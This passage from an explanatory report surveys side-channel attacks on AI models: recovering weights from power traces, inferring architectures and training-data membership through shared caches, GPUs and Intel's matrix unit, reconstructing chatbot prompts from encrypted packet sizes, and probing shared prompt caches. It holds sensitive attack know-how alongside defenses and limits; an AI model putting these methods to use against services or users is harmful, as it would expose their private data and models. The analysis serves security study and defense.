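| AES cipher | 1 (first round) | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the networks needed hundreds or thousands of times as many traces just for a working copy. None of the networks was copied exactly. Even in the smallest, some weights were still wrong after 150,000 traces. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have about the same number of weights, so depth matters more than size. The single attempt on ResNet-18 used 200,000 traces, took 2,400 hours of GPU time, cost over $5,000, and failed in the second-to-last layer.

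Rounding is one reason weights are hard to recover. A 16-bit floating-point number has only 11 significant binary digits, and the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 0.5 and 1 the gap is about 0.0005, but between 8 and 16 it is about 0.008. Suppose an observer is trying to tell a weight of 0.5 from the next number up, 0.5005, when the input is 1. If the running sum is zero, the results differ. If the sum is already 8, both results round to 8.5, so the signal is the same for either weight.

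Such collisions become more frequent as the sum grows. For the first weight in a filter, a guess that was off by the smallest possible amount gave the same result as the true weight for about a quarter of inputs. For the second weight it was about half, and for weights late in a long sum it was nearly all. The largest filters in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 add up 4,608 products. Ciphers like AES, by contrast, work with exact bits instead of rounded fractions, and their designers made sure that a small change in the key changes the result a lot.

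The leakage models discard information too. If all the inputs to a filter are positive, reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of every sum, but the number of changed bits stays the same, apart from the first step. In one run, this sign error made the copy consistently misclassify one of the ten categories. The researchers could correct it with a few labelled pictures, but the repair takes more work in networks where the error affects many layers.

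The data also becomes less varied deeper in the network, which hinders CPA because it works by comparing the signal across many different inputs. A network trained to sort photographs gradually discards everything that doesn't help with sorting them, and many values in the deeper layers are zero. If the input to a weight is always zero, the weight never affects the running sum and leaves nothing to measure. In a cipher, the data tends to become more varied, because the output is meant to look random.

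Realistic inputs reduce this problem. Attacks on ciphers typically use random inputs, as did earlier attacks on neural networks. Qaiss and colleagues found that ordinary photographs worked much better, especially in the deeper layers, presumably because they produce more varied values there. It also helps to choose, for each weight, the position in the image where its inputs vary most. Without this technique, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

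The earlier practice of testing on untrained models is misleading. With random weights like those in the BarraCUDA tests, the numbers in the eight-layer network grew until they exceeded what 16 bits can hold. With the standard starting values for training, they shrank towards zero. In both untrained networks, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on, while it got much further in the trained one. Success in the first layer of a random model is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack works in the deeper layers of a trained one.

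These problems accumulate from layer to layer. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for a good approximation of the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. The number can't double with every layer, because the eleventh would then need 256,000 traces, and 20,000 were enough to produce a working copy. Three networks are also a small basis for a general law, especially since the figure for ResNet-18 is only a lower limit. But GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 transformer blocks, so even with much slower growth, copying models like it would take far too many traces to be practical.

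### Adding realistic noise

Even small amounts of noise greatly increased the number of traces needed. The signal in this simulation is the number of changed bits in a 16-bit number, so it never exceeds 16. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4, the attack on the eight-layer network needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At a standard deviation of 8 it needed 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were too few.

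The researchers estimated the noise in a real attack by recreating BarraCUDA's experiment in their simulation and adjusting the noise until the results matched, which gave a standard deviation of about 850. The estimate is indirect because they couldn't determine the signal-to-noise ratio from the original data. The recreated experiment used random weights and supplied the attack with the true earlier values. Under these conditions, the attack recovered about 86 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 76 per cent in the second.

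They then made the test realistic by using a trained EfficientNet, ordinary images and an attacker who has to rely on their own earlier guesses. With 12.24 million traces, the bitwise accuracy, the share of weights correct to the last bit, fell to 33.9 per cent in the first layer (about 293 of 864 weights) and 1.74 per cent in the second (about 5 of 288). The attack did about as badly on the eight-layer network, with 38.3 per cent of the first layer correct. At this level of noise, a well-funded attacker wouldn't even get a reliable first layer, although BarraCUDA had expected one to be able to recover a whole model.

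### Exact copies and working copies

A thief who wants to offer a competing service needs only a copy that works about as well as the original (functional extraction), not exact extraction. In the noise-free results, a copy of the eight-layer network made with 5,000 traces classified pictures as well as the original, although some of its weights were wrong and stayed wrong after 150,000 traces. The copy was also as useful as the original for preparing inputs that fool the model.

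This seems to conflict with the survey in which Horváth and colleagues warned that slight errors can make a copy useless. In their simulations MobileNet, a compact image-recognition network, kept an accuracy above 77.8 per cent only if the correlation between recovered and true weights was at least 0.9994. The best attacks at the time reached a correlation of 0.9975. DenseNet-121 tolerated larger errors than MobileNet despite having far more layers.

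The difference lies in the kind of error. The survey added random noise to all the weights, while the errors in the newer study's noise-free attacks were mostly near misses, which later steps often removed. When one weight was wrong in its last digit, rounding made over 80 per cent of the running sums correct again within a few steps. The common activation function that turns negative values into zero also helps, since it removes any difference between two negative numbers. With noisy recordings, the wrong guesses needn't be near misses, so the survey's warning may be the better guide to a real attack.

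The number of traces needed for a working copy also depended on the leakage model, rising from 5,000 when counting changed bits to 20,000 when counting 1-bits.

Recovering only the early layers can still be useful. The observer can tell where the attack breaks down, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers up to that point and trained the rest on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, and the more useful the copy was for preparing inputs that cause errors. However, they compared this with training a model from scratch. Many thieves could start from a free public model instead, and the early layers of image-recognition networks tend to be similar. The experiment also used layers from the noise-free attack, and with realistic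 noise there may be no usable layers.

### What would change the verdict

On present evidence, it isn't practical to steal a large language model's weights through its power consumption or radio emissions. The models most at risk are small ones on simple chips that anyone can buy. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that cleaner recordings and more traces alone will make the attack practical on large models, and expect that doing so would take new methods.

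One possible approach is to learn the leakage instead of assuming it. In *Guess My Weight*, released in October, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recorded 50,000 traces from a microcontroller running networks with known weights, and used them to build statistical profiles of the signal. They then recovered all 32 bits of an unknown weight, 1.43. The attack succeeded in 99 per cent of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more. The hardest wrong guesses to rule out were a half, a quarter and other such fractions of the true weight, because halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent.

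The result shows that a weight can be recovered at full precision on such a chip, where the earlier microcontroller attack had recovered seven bits. But the network was tiny, and this was the easiest of its 67 weights to recover. Because it was the first weight in the first layer, its input was known and there was no running sum to introduce rounding or carry over earlier mistakes. The attack was also easier because the chip did its floating-point arithmetic in software, slowly and one operation at a time, and because the profiles came from the same board that was attacked.

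Whole-number weights are the largest gap in the evidence. Developers often convert models to 8 or even 4 bits to make them faster, particularly for small devices, but the November study used only 16-bit floating-point numbers. It suggests that whole numbers may be easier to attack, because a running sum of them doesn't need rounding, which is one of the main causes of collisions. BarraCUDA's results also suggest this, with an average of 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights and as many as 20 million for 16-bit ones. An attack could still be difficult, because the hardware adds several whole-number products at once and the lack of variety in deep layers would remain.

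Attackers could also get more out of each trace by combining several moments that involve the same weight, as *Kraken* did. The November simulation used only one position of each filter per trace. Nobody has tested how far combining moments would reduce the number of traces needed for a deep, trained network. Another approach is to calculate the weights instead of measuring them. Qaiss and colleagues cite work by Coqueret and colleagues (2026), who used emissions to find out which units in a network were switched on, then calculated the weights from that and the model's answers. The mathematical attacks this approach builds on have so far worked only for fairly small, simple networks, usually with 64-bit numbers.

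The clearest reason to revise the judgment that recovering weights is hard would be a physical attack that recovers every layer of a trained model, using its own results from earlier layers to recover later ones. Recovering a complete LoRA addition from a fine-tuned language model would be a smaller and perhaps more likely step, even if the attack needed a sensor right next to the chip.

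## Leaks between programs that share a machine

The attacks on weights so far need a sensor close to the chip. An observer who rents space on the same machine can use a program of their own instead. The program repeats some simple task and records how long it takes. If another customer's program is using the same part of the machine, the task usually takes longer. In simplified form, each measurement is

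t = t₀ + d + e

where t₀ is the time the task takes on an idle machine, d is the delay from the other program and e is noise. Engineers call this competition contention. It can arise in a cache, in the memory controller (the circuit that handles requests to main memory) or in the links between GPUs, which Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) used in *NVBleed*. A related leak comes from what a program leaves behind. It may have pushed the observer's data out of a cache, for example, or left a circuit switched on that would otherwise have powered down.

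The observer needs no physical access and often no administrator rights, and never reads the other customer's data. But they have to get their program onto the same machine, which is difficult in a cloud with thousands of servers.

### Architectures from caches and GPU schedules

In *Cache Telepathy* (2020), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas recovered the architectures of image-recognition networks running on ordinary processors (CPUs). A CPU multiplies large matrices in blocks that fit into its cache, and the block size is public or easy to work out. By timing their own use of the cache, the observer can count the blocks. The count gives the size of the matrices, and this in turn gives the size of the layers. In a convolutional layer, for example, each filter has

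n = D × R²

weights, where D is the number of values per pixel in the layer's input and R is the filter's width. If n is 576 and the previous layer produced 64 values per pixel, R must be √(576/64) = 3.

The attack leaves some settings ambiguous, so it produces a shortlist of possible architectures. For VGG-16, it narrowed more than 5.4 × 10¹² possibilities to 16, and for ResNet-50, more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. An attacker could train all 16 VGG-16 candidates and keep the best one, but would learn nothing about the original model's weights.

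Yan and colleagues assumed in their 2018 preprint that the attacker could use techniques from earlier research to get onto the victim's processor, and could study the victim's mathematics library in advance. A later attack, DeepCache (2024), does not need a shared library. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it divides a record of cache activity into layers and compares each layer with a reference collection.

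The best-known early attack on GPUs is Leaky DNN (2020). Programs on the same GPU often take turns, and Leaky DNN measured the delays when the GPU switched between them. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the attacker running several small programs at once to slow the victim down, which left time for more measurements per layer. Leaky DNN then used neural networks and common design rules to infer the architecture from these measurements, much as Maia and Xiao's later work did with magnetic traces. It reconstructed the architectures of the image-recognition networks ZFNet and VGG16 with high precision.

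Leaky DNN relied on an Nvidia profiling tool. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues showed that an ordinary program can observe the turns without privileged access to the GPU's performance counters. The GPU limits how long a turn can last. If the observer's program needs slightly more than one turn, the GPU interrupts it, and its total time then includes the other program's turn. A classifier used the pattern of these times to identify which of 20 well-known models the other program was training. It averaged 94 per cent on a score that penalises both missed and false identifications. The score fell to 86 per cent when a fixed number of background programs were also running, and to as low as 50 per cent when that number varied. Even 50 per cent is far better than guessing among 20 models, but the classifier can't reconstruct a model it has never seen.

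### Power saving in Intel's matrix unit

Recent Intel server processors have a matrix unit, AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions), in each core. To save power, the processor switches an idle unit off in stages, and switching it on again takes time. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) found five stages that Intel hadn't documented. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is fully on, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer idle periods. The longest delay is about ten microseconds.

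The team identified power saving as the cause largely by ruling out other explanations. The stages remained when the researchers fixed the processor's frequency, switched off its usual sleep modes or changed the numbers in the calculation. The processor's power draw also fell in steps, from 142.1 watts with the unit on to 138.5 watts in the deepest stage.

The two programs run on the same core, and the operating system switches between them. When the observer's program gets its turn, it times a multiplication on the matrix unit. The multiplication is fast if the other program used the unit recently and slow otherwise. This isn't contention in the strict sense, because the programs don't use the unit at the same moment.

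This would reveal little for most models, but it matters for those that do different amounts of work for different inputs. Some have an early exit, which skips the remaining layers if the model already has an answer with high confidence.

### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference, which means trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, usually relies on the model's confidence scores. For example, a model that identifies dog breeds might give a score of 99 per cent for a photo from its training data, but only 80 per cent for a new photo of a similar dog. A photographer who can see these scores could submit their own pictures and make a reasonable guess about whether the company trained the model on them.

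A company can prevent this by hiding the confidence figures, but information can still leak if the model exits early whenever it is more than 95 per cent sure. The familiar photo then needs fewer layers than the new one, and an observer on the same core can detect the difference from the state of the matrix unit, without seeing any of the model's output.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this attack on a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12. It correctly identified 78 per cent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of other examples as training data, which averages to 81 per cent accuracy if the two groups are the same size. In a separate test the attack recognised every early exit, so most of its errors probably arise because the model's confidence is an imperfect sign of whether an example was in the training data, rather than from the hardware measurement.

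How useful 81 per cent is depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose someone checks 10,000 medical records, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack would flag 78 of those 100, but also 16 per cent of the other 9,900, or 1,584. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged records would have been in the training data. The attack would be more useful to a publisher that knows a company used either all or none of its 100 articles. The publisher would expect about 78 flags if the company used them and 16 if it didn't, so it could easily tell which had happened.

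The test conditions also favoured the attack. The training set had only 784 English sentences, which a model of this depth may largely memorise. Large language models are trained on far more text, and on much of it only a few times, so their confidence should be a weaker sign that a given text was in the training data.

Developers sometimes hide early exits by adding dummy work, so that every input takes the same time. An attacker can still detect the exits if the dummy work doesn't use the matrix unit. In a test with a six-layer network for reading handwritten digits, the full and shortened calculations took essentially the same time, yet the attack told them apart with 99.7 per cent accuracy. The attack was less reliable when the early exit skipped only one or two layers.

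### Which expert answered?

A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them. Kalyanapu and colleagues built one with two experts, one with 24 layers and a smaller one whose depth they varied. The attack always identified the active expert when the depths differed by at least eight layers. Its accuracy was 90 per cent for a difference of five layers, 69 per cent for three and 46 per cent for two, which is no better than chance.

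This makes the result less worrying for current language models than it sounds. The experts in Mixtral, the public model the team based its test on, are all the same size, so the amount of work wouldn't reveal which one was active. In NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, co-author Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz said that revealing which experts responded leaks sensitive private information. But the published tests only identify the expert, without using it to infer anything about the user's text.

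The team also searched popular AI software for other places where private information determines whether the matrix unit runs. It found more than a dozen, including code that reuses earlier results when a prompt repeats, but built working attacks for only some of them.

### Closing the leak

Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 the server manufacturer Lenovo released a firmware update that removed the two slowest stages. According to Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues' *GateBleed* slides, the update stops a variant that sends stolen data over a network, but the attacks on AI models still work because three stages remain. Monitoring software currently helps little, as three detectors that look for unusual processor activity recognised at most 10 per cent of GATEBLEED attacks, even after retraining.

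Keeping the matrix unit on all the time would close the leak but use up to 12 per cent more power. Keeping it in the deepest stage would slow the work by 35 per cent. Kalyanapu and colleagues prefer to reset the unit whenever the core switches to another program. With fewer than ten switches a second, this raises power use by less than 2 per cent and reduces speed by less than 2 per cent. With 1,000 switches a second, it raises power use by nearly 12 per cent and reduces speed by 30 per cent.

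Mirbagher Ajorpaz told NC State that the overhead of such fixes is unacceptable in production. The team's own measurements suggest this is too pessimistic for servers that rarely switch between customers.

### Finding the zeros among the weights

The matrix unit's speed also depends on the numbers it multiplies. In *THOR* (2025), Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, who all also worked on GATEBLEED, timed 1,000 multiplications. These took 54,005 cycles on average when none of the numbers were zeros, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were. The unit apparently skips some of the work for zeros.

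This lets someone who can send inputs to a model find out which of its weights are zero. If a weight is zero, the multiplication takes the same time whatever the input is. If it isn't, a non-zero input takes longer than a zero. The attacker sends many random patterns of zeros and non-zero numbers and checks which positions tend to be non-zero when the response is slow. The attacker's program can run on a different core from the model because it measures response time, not the state of the unit.

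For 64 weights, the method was 60 per cent accurate after five minutes, not much better than guessing, and fully accurate after 50 minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take about a year and a half. The attack also doesn't recover the values of the non-zero weights. The test network had only one layer, so the attacker could choose the numbers that the weights multiplied. In a deeper network, most weights multiply the outputs of earlier layers, which an attacker has much less control over.

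Dizani and colleagues suggest that the pattern of zeros could help an attacker prepare inputs that cause errors, or reveal something about the training data, but they tested neither. The timing difference is significant only when the unit has been idle, so keeping it switched on also defends against this attack.

### Separate GPUs, shared main memory

Customers who each rent their own GPU don't share cores, caches or built-in GPU memory, but they may still share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be enough for a leak. The attacker's program on one GPU repeatedly reads its own data from main memory and times the reads. The reads can slow down when another GPU writes to main memory through the same controller.

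The delay depends on both how much the other GPU writes and how widely it spreads those writes. Main memory is divided into small units called pages, and a translation circuit looks up where each page is. The circuit stores recent results, so it needs few new lookups when a GPU keeps using the same few pages. Writing to many pages requires frequent new lookups, which read from main memory and so compete with the attacker's reads.

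At a constant four gigabytes per second, the attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the writes covered a large region than when they covered a small one. The effect disappeared when the team switched off address translation and returned when they switched it back on. This supports the explanation, although switching off translation may also change how data reaches memory in other ways.

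The team then tried to learn something about language models from these delays:

| What the attacker wants to know | Result | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generating text? | 0.89 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 1.5-billion-weight model, in half-second intervals |
| How long is each answer? | Rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 | Five models; the researchers set the lengths |
| How long is each answer? | Rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.80 | Some answers ended naturally, the rest at a length limit |
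| Did the model refuse? | 95.5 per cent | Smallest model, 0.5 billion weights |
| Did the model refuse? | 65 and 82 per cent | 14-billion-weight model, two of three attempts |

Each refusal figure averages the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on ordinary answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The attacker can recognise a refusal only by its shorter duration. This method failed for Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden questions at full length, and was unreliable for Llama-3.1-8B.

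The correlations for answer length depend on the attacker being able to tell where one answer ends and the next begins. In tests with three larger models, the attacker could do this in only six of nine attempts. It also required pauses of about two seconds between requests. When the model handled two requests at a time, the attacker's program detected only two of 60 answers. When the attacker only had to sort answers into short, medium and long, the method was usually no better than a crude measure of how busy the model was.

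The victim must also write to main memory steadily, at an average of roughly two gigabytes per second or more in the team's synthetic tests. This can happen when a model is too large for its GPU and keeps some of its data in main memory. Song and colleagues also tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with an add-on that moves the KV cache to main memory. The attacker did no better than chance in any of the four configurations they tried, including one with 48 simultaneous requests. The writes came in short bursts, and their average rate was low. A small company running a model slightly too large for its rented GPU is therefore a better target than a busy commercial service.

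The same effect works as a covert channel. A program on one GPU sent data to a program on another at 20 bits per second, with at most 2 per cent errors. At this speed, a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds to send, but a model with a billion 16-bit weights would take 25 years.

### What isolation removes

Cloud providers can separate customers to different degrees, and each step removes some of these leaks.

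| Arrangement | What customers still share | Effect on the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing on one GPU | The whole GPU, in turns | Leaky DNN and TIMESLICE-SANDWICH apply |
| Partitioned GPU | Parts of the GPU and the server's main memory | Should remove leaks from taking turns |
| Separate GPUs in one server | Main memory, and possibly the CPU and links between GPUs | Removes leaks inside the GPU |
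| Whole server for one customer | Nothing inside the server | Removes every leak that needs a stranger's program on the machine |

Partitioning is the least certain of these. Nvidia's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides a large GPU into instances with their own hardware, including their own sections of the cache. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, presents a side-channel attack on this division of the cache. Nvidia's MPS feature lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time, but it isn't a substitute for partitioning, because Kim and colleagues could still observe turns with it switched on.

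The provider can assign customers with separate GPUs to different memory controllers. In Song and colleagues' tests on a server with two processors, a victim on the same controller delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, and one on the other controller delayed them by only 0.3. Alternatively, the victim can write constantly to a large region of memory to hide its real activity. With a region of 256 mebibytes (about 268 million bytes), even an attacker who adapted to the defence could only guess. This defence uses extra memory bandwidth, and the team hasn't measured its full overhead.

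The CPU needs its own defenses. Giving each customer whole cores prevents GATEBLEED's local attack, which only works on a shared core. Ordinary virtual machines don't prevent it. Cache Telepathy works between cores on the same chip, so stopping it requires either separate chips or a divided cache. Mohammadi and colleagues note that dividing the cache reduces performance on shared systems.

Renting the whole server is the simplest solution, but it is expensive for a customer who needs only one GPU. It doesn't protect against hostile code among the customer's own programs, or against the machine's operator, which confidential computing is meant to do. Attacks like THOR's, which time the model's responses, could in principle still work over the network, though the timing differences would be much harder to measure.

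### Do frontier models share hardware with strangers?

Song and colleagues describe renting out individual GPUs in the same server to different customers as an existing practice, but none of these studies measured how often this happens, or whether the GPUs that run the most capable models are ever rented this way. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that they rarely are.

The main reason is size. The *GateBleed* slides mention a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs 671 gigabytes, but a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, a common configuration in recent years, has only 640. The model takes up more than a whole server, so no GPU is left for a stranger's program. Newer GPUs have more memory, but a provider also needs room for its customers' KV caches, and a popular service has enough traffic to keep many servers busy.

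The experiments don't show that the attacks would work on such models, either. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and the GATEBLEED and THOR tests used far smaller ones. Cache Telepathy dates from a time when Facebook relied heavily on CPUs to run its models and most of Amazon's machine types for this work were CPU-based, as Yan and colleagues noted in 2018.

Sharing a server is more plausible for companies that run a small or fine-tuned model on one rented GPU or a few CPU cores. They can ask their provider which parts of the server other customers use. Customers of the largest services may still share the model's KV cache with strangers, which can leak prompts through response times even if the service has every server to itself.

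## What timing and encrypted traffic reveal about prompts and answers

Customers' prompts and answers can leak to someone who neither touches the hardware nor rents space on it. An internet provider or another guest on a café's wifi can record the encrypted traffic between a customer and the service, and another customer can time the service's responses. Both leaks come from techniques that make language models feel fast.

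### Why the traffic follows the text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A long answer can take many seconds, so most services stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides what a packet contains but not how large it is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

encrypted size = original size + C

where C is a small constant. If C is 100 bytes, packets of 105 and 107 bytes contain tokens of five and seven characters. This would fit "severability", a common word in contracts, which DeepSeek's models split into "sever" and "ability", according to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*. Many other pairs of tokens have the same lengths, but far fewer sensible sentences fit a sequence of a hundred.

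The gaps between packets also carry information. Some services use speculative decoding, in which a quick process proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in bursts. The total time can also reveal information because it depends on the length of the answer. McDonald and Bar Or cite research that used length to infer the target language of a translation.

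In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky reconstructed text from packet sizes by training a language model to write plausible sentences whose tokens had the observed lengths. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), this attack reconstructed 29 per cent of the answers in commercial assistants' traffic and inferred the topic of 55 per cent. It relied on each packet containing one token or a fixed number of tokens. Cloudflare, which runs AI models and relays traffic to others, responded by adding filler of random length to each token. Many services now put a varying number of tokens in each packet, which also defeats the original method.

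### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could tell that a conversation was about one topic, the legality of money laundering, which is an easier task than recovering text. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about this topic and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from major providers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and added random spaces to make every request different so that stored results couldn't affect the timing.

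Three types of classifier then learned to separate the two groups by the sizes and timing of the packets. A fifth of the money-laundering questions appeared only in the final test, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by memorising the answers to particular wordings. The score combines two quantities:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all conversations on the topic

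A classifier that flags more conversations usually gains recall but loses precision, so the score averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The best classifier for each model scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models, between 82 and 84 per cent on Google's Gemini models, and 71 and 78 per cent on Amazon's two Nova models. Packet sizes usually mattered more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100 per cent using sizes alone and 64 per cent using timing alone.

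The unrelated questions covered topics as different as rainbows and coding courses, which made this test easier. The results therefore don't show whether a classifier could distinguish questions about money laundering from questions about tax fraud.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested broader categories, such as summarising, programming and mathematics. Their classifier chose the right one of six categories 76.7 per cent of the time. It also identified which of ten models was answering with 97.7 per cent accuracy. When teams of AI agents worked on a task together, the traffic revealed which of ten types of task they were doing with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy. The researchers used small open models on their own server and only ten prompts per category, so performance on a commercial service with varied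 users could be much lower.

### When the topic is rare

False alarms can outnumber correct flags when an observer monitors a whole network, as in the search for training data among medical records. Suppose 100 of a million conversations concern the sensitive topic. A classifier that flags half of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest produces 50 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only one flag in 200 is right. If the false-alarm rate is one in 10,000 instead, there are about 100 false flags and a third of all flags are right.

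McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to one. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100 per cent at a recall of 20 per cent, so the observer would find one in five relevant conversations with no false alarms. For eight of these models, projected precision was still 100 per cent at a recall of 50 per cent.

These projections rest on a much smaller test. For four models, precision fell straight from 100 to 10.5 per cent as recall rose from 20 to 50. That is what one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce:

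0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 0.105

A projected precision of 100 per cent therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a couple of thousand questions, which is too few to establish a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000. If false alarms actually occurred once in 5,000 questions, precision at 20 per cent recall would be about 9 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. However, an observer could wait for several suspicious conversations from the same person. The attack on GPT-4o also kept improving as the researchers gave it more training data.

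### Reconstructing whole conversations

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover both the prompt and the answer. They examined seven common ways of deploying a model and attacked six of them. The seven included DeepSeek's own chatbot, direct access to GPT-4o for programmers, and chatbots that other companies build on such models.

The attacker first sends thousands of similar questions to the application the victim uses and records the traffic. The attacker's system then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A language model writes an answer on the same subject that fits the observed packet sizes, and another guesses the prompt. The system submits its guesses to the application, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's and repeats the process up to three times. For 1,200 conversations, this required $55 in fees and about 150 hours of GPU time.

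The test conversations were medical questionnaires, each about one of ten diseases, and contract clauses, each of one of ten types. The system identified the correct disease or clause type in 73 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the deployment. The table shows how closely the reconstructed answers matched the originals, where 1 means identical. The first row gives the similarity of the best matches among the attacker's own recordings, before any reconstruction.

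| Deployment | Medical: meaning | Medical: characters | Legal: meaning | Legal: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches before reconstruction | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, programmers' access | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, programmers' access | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

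For medical answers, much of the similarity in meaning came from finding a patient with similar symptoms in the attacker's collection. The exact words were much harder to recover, except from the chatbot built on GPT-4o. The medical prompts were filled-in forms, so the best matches already scored 0.94 for meaning and reconstruction added almost nothing. The legal prompts were individual contract clauses, and reconstruction raised their score only from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

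Zhang and colleagues report a 95 per cent success rate, but they count an attack as successful if the average similarity is at least 50 per cent. That threshold is low, because a different patient's form scores 0.94. A company should assume that such an observer can learn what type of clause its lawyers are working on, though the experiments don't show that the observer could read the clause.

The attacker also has to know which application the victim uses and roughly what people ask it. In a larger test with 100 types of clause, the system passed the 50 per cent threshold for 87.6 per cent of conversations in one deployment and 97.9 per cent in another, but preparation took 80,000 queries and cost $1,000. A general-purpose assistant would require a far broader collection.

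### Prompts in a shared cache

If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the service can reuse the intermediate results in the model's KV cache and start answering sooner. The match has to begin at the first token, because the results for each token depend on everything before it.

If customers share the cache, one can test a guess about another's prompt. Suppose a law firm begins all its prompts with the same confidential instructions, and a competitor has what may be a leaked copy. The competitor sends the copy to the same service. A fast first token suggests that someone has used those instructions recently, though it doesn't reveal who.

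Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this effect in September and October 2024, and reported the results in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent, and compared response times with and without an earlier request that began the same way. They found that eight providers cached prompts, and that seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The OpenAI model affected was one that turns text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared its cache only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, and OpenAI fixed its leak before publication.

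The audit also revealed that in OpenAI's search model, each token depends only on earlier tokens, an architectural detail OpenAI hadn't published. The model's cache could match two prompts with the same beginning but different endings, which is possible only with this design.

Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder than confirming a guess. An attacker could in principle try every possible next token, keep the one that gets a fast response and continue from there. Gu and colleagues couldn't make this work because one extra cached token changes the response time too little. Repeating the measurement doesn't easily help, since the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. Other researchers have reconstructed prompts this way on servers they controlled, but according to Gu and colleagues, one such attack needed over 200 measurements per token and faced no network delays.

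### Busy servers and shared accounts

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing difference that reveals a cache hit was largest for long prompts and large models. It nearly disappeared when many requests arrived each second, because requests then spent more time in the queue than the cache saved.

Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing difference between cached and uncached prompts on a server running a model with 8 billion weights for real users. The signal's strength, which is the gap between the two average times divided by the spread of the individual times, was 0.78 with ordinary traffic and fell to 0.21 when two programs sent additional requests. Adding more programs made no clear further difference. Laboratory results from a lightly loaded machine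 can therefore exaggerate the danger, although an attacker can wait until traffic is low.

Some services report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache, usually because cached tokens are cheaper. The provider discloses this count on purpose, so it isn't strictly a side channel, but it gives the same information as timing, without the noise.

These counts exposed a problem with relays, companies that give customers access to many providers through one account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports tests from late 2025 in which OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches separate when the customers used them directly. The separation failed when customers went through the relay OpenRouter, which used its own account with each provider. At Groq, every test prompt sent by one OpenRouter customer was then cached for another. At OpenAI, this happened for 4.8 per cent of requests. The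 leak disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own keys for the providers. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after receiving access.

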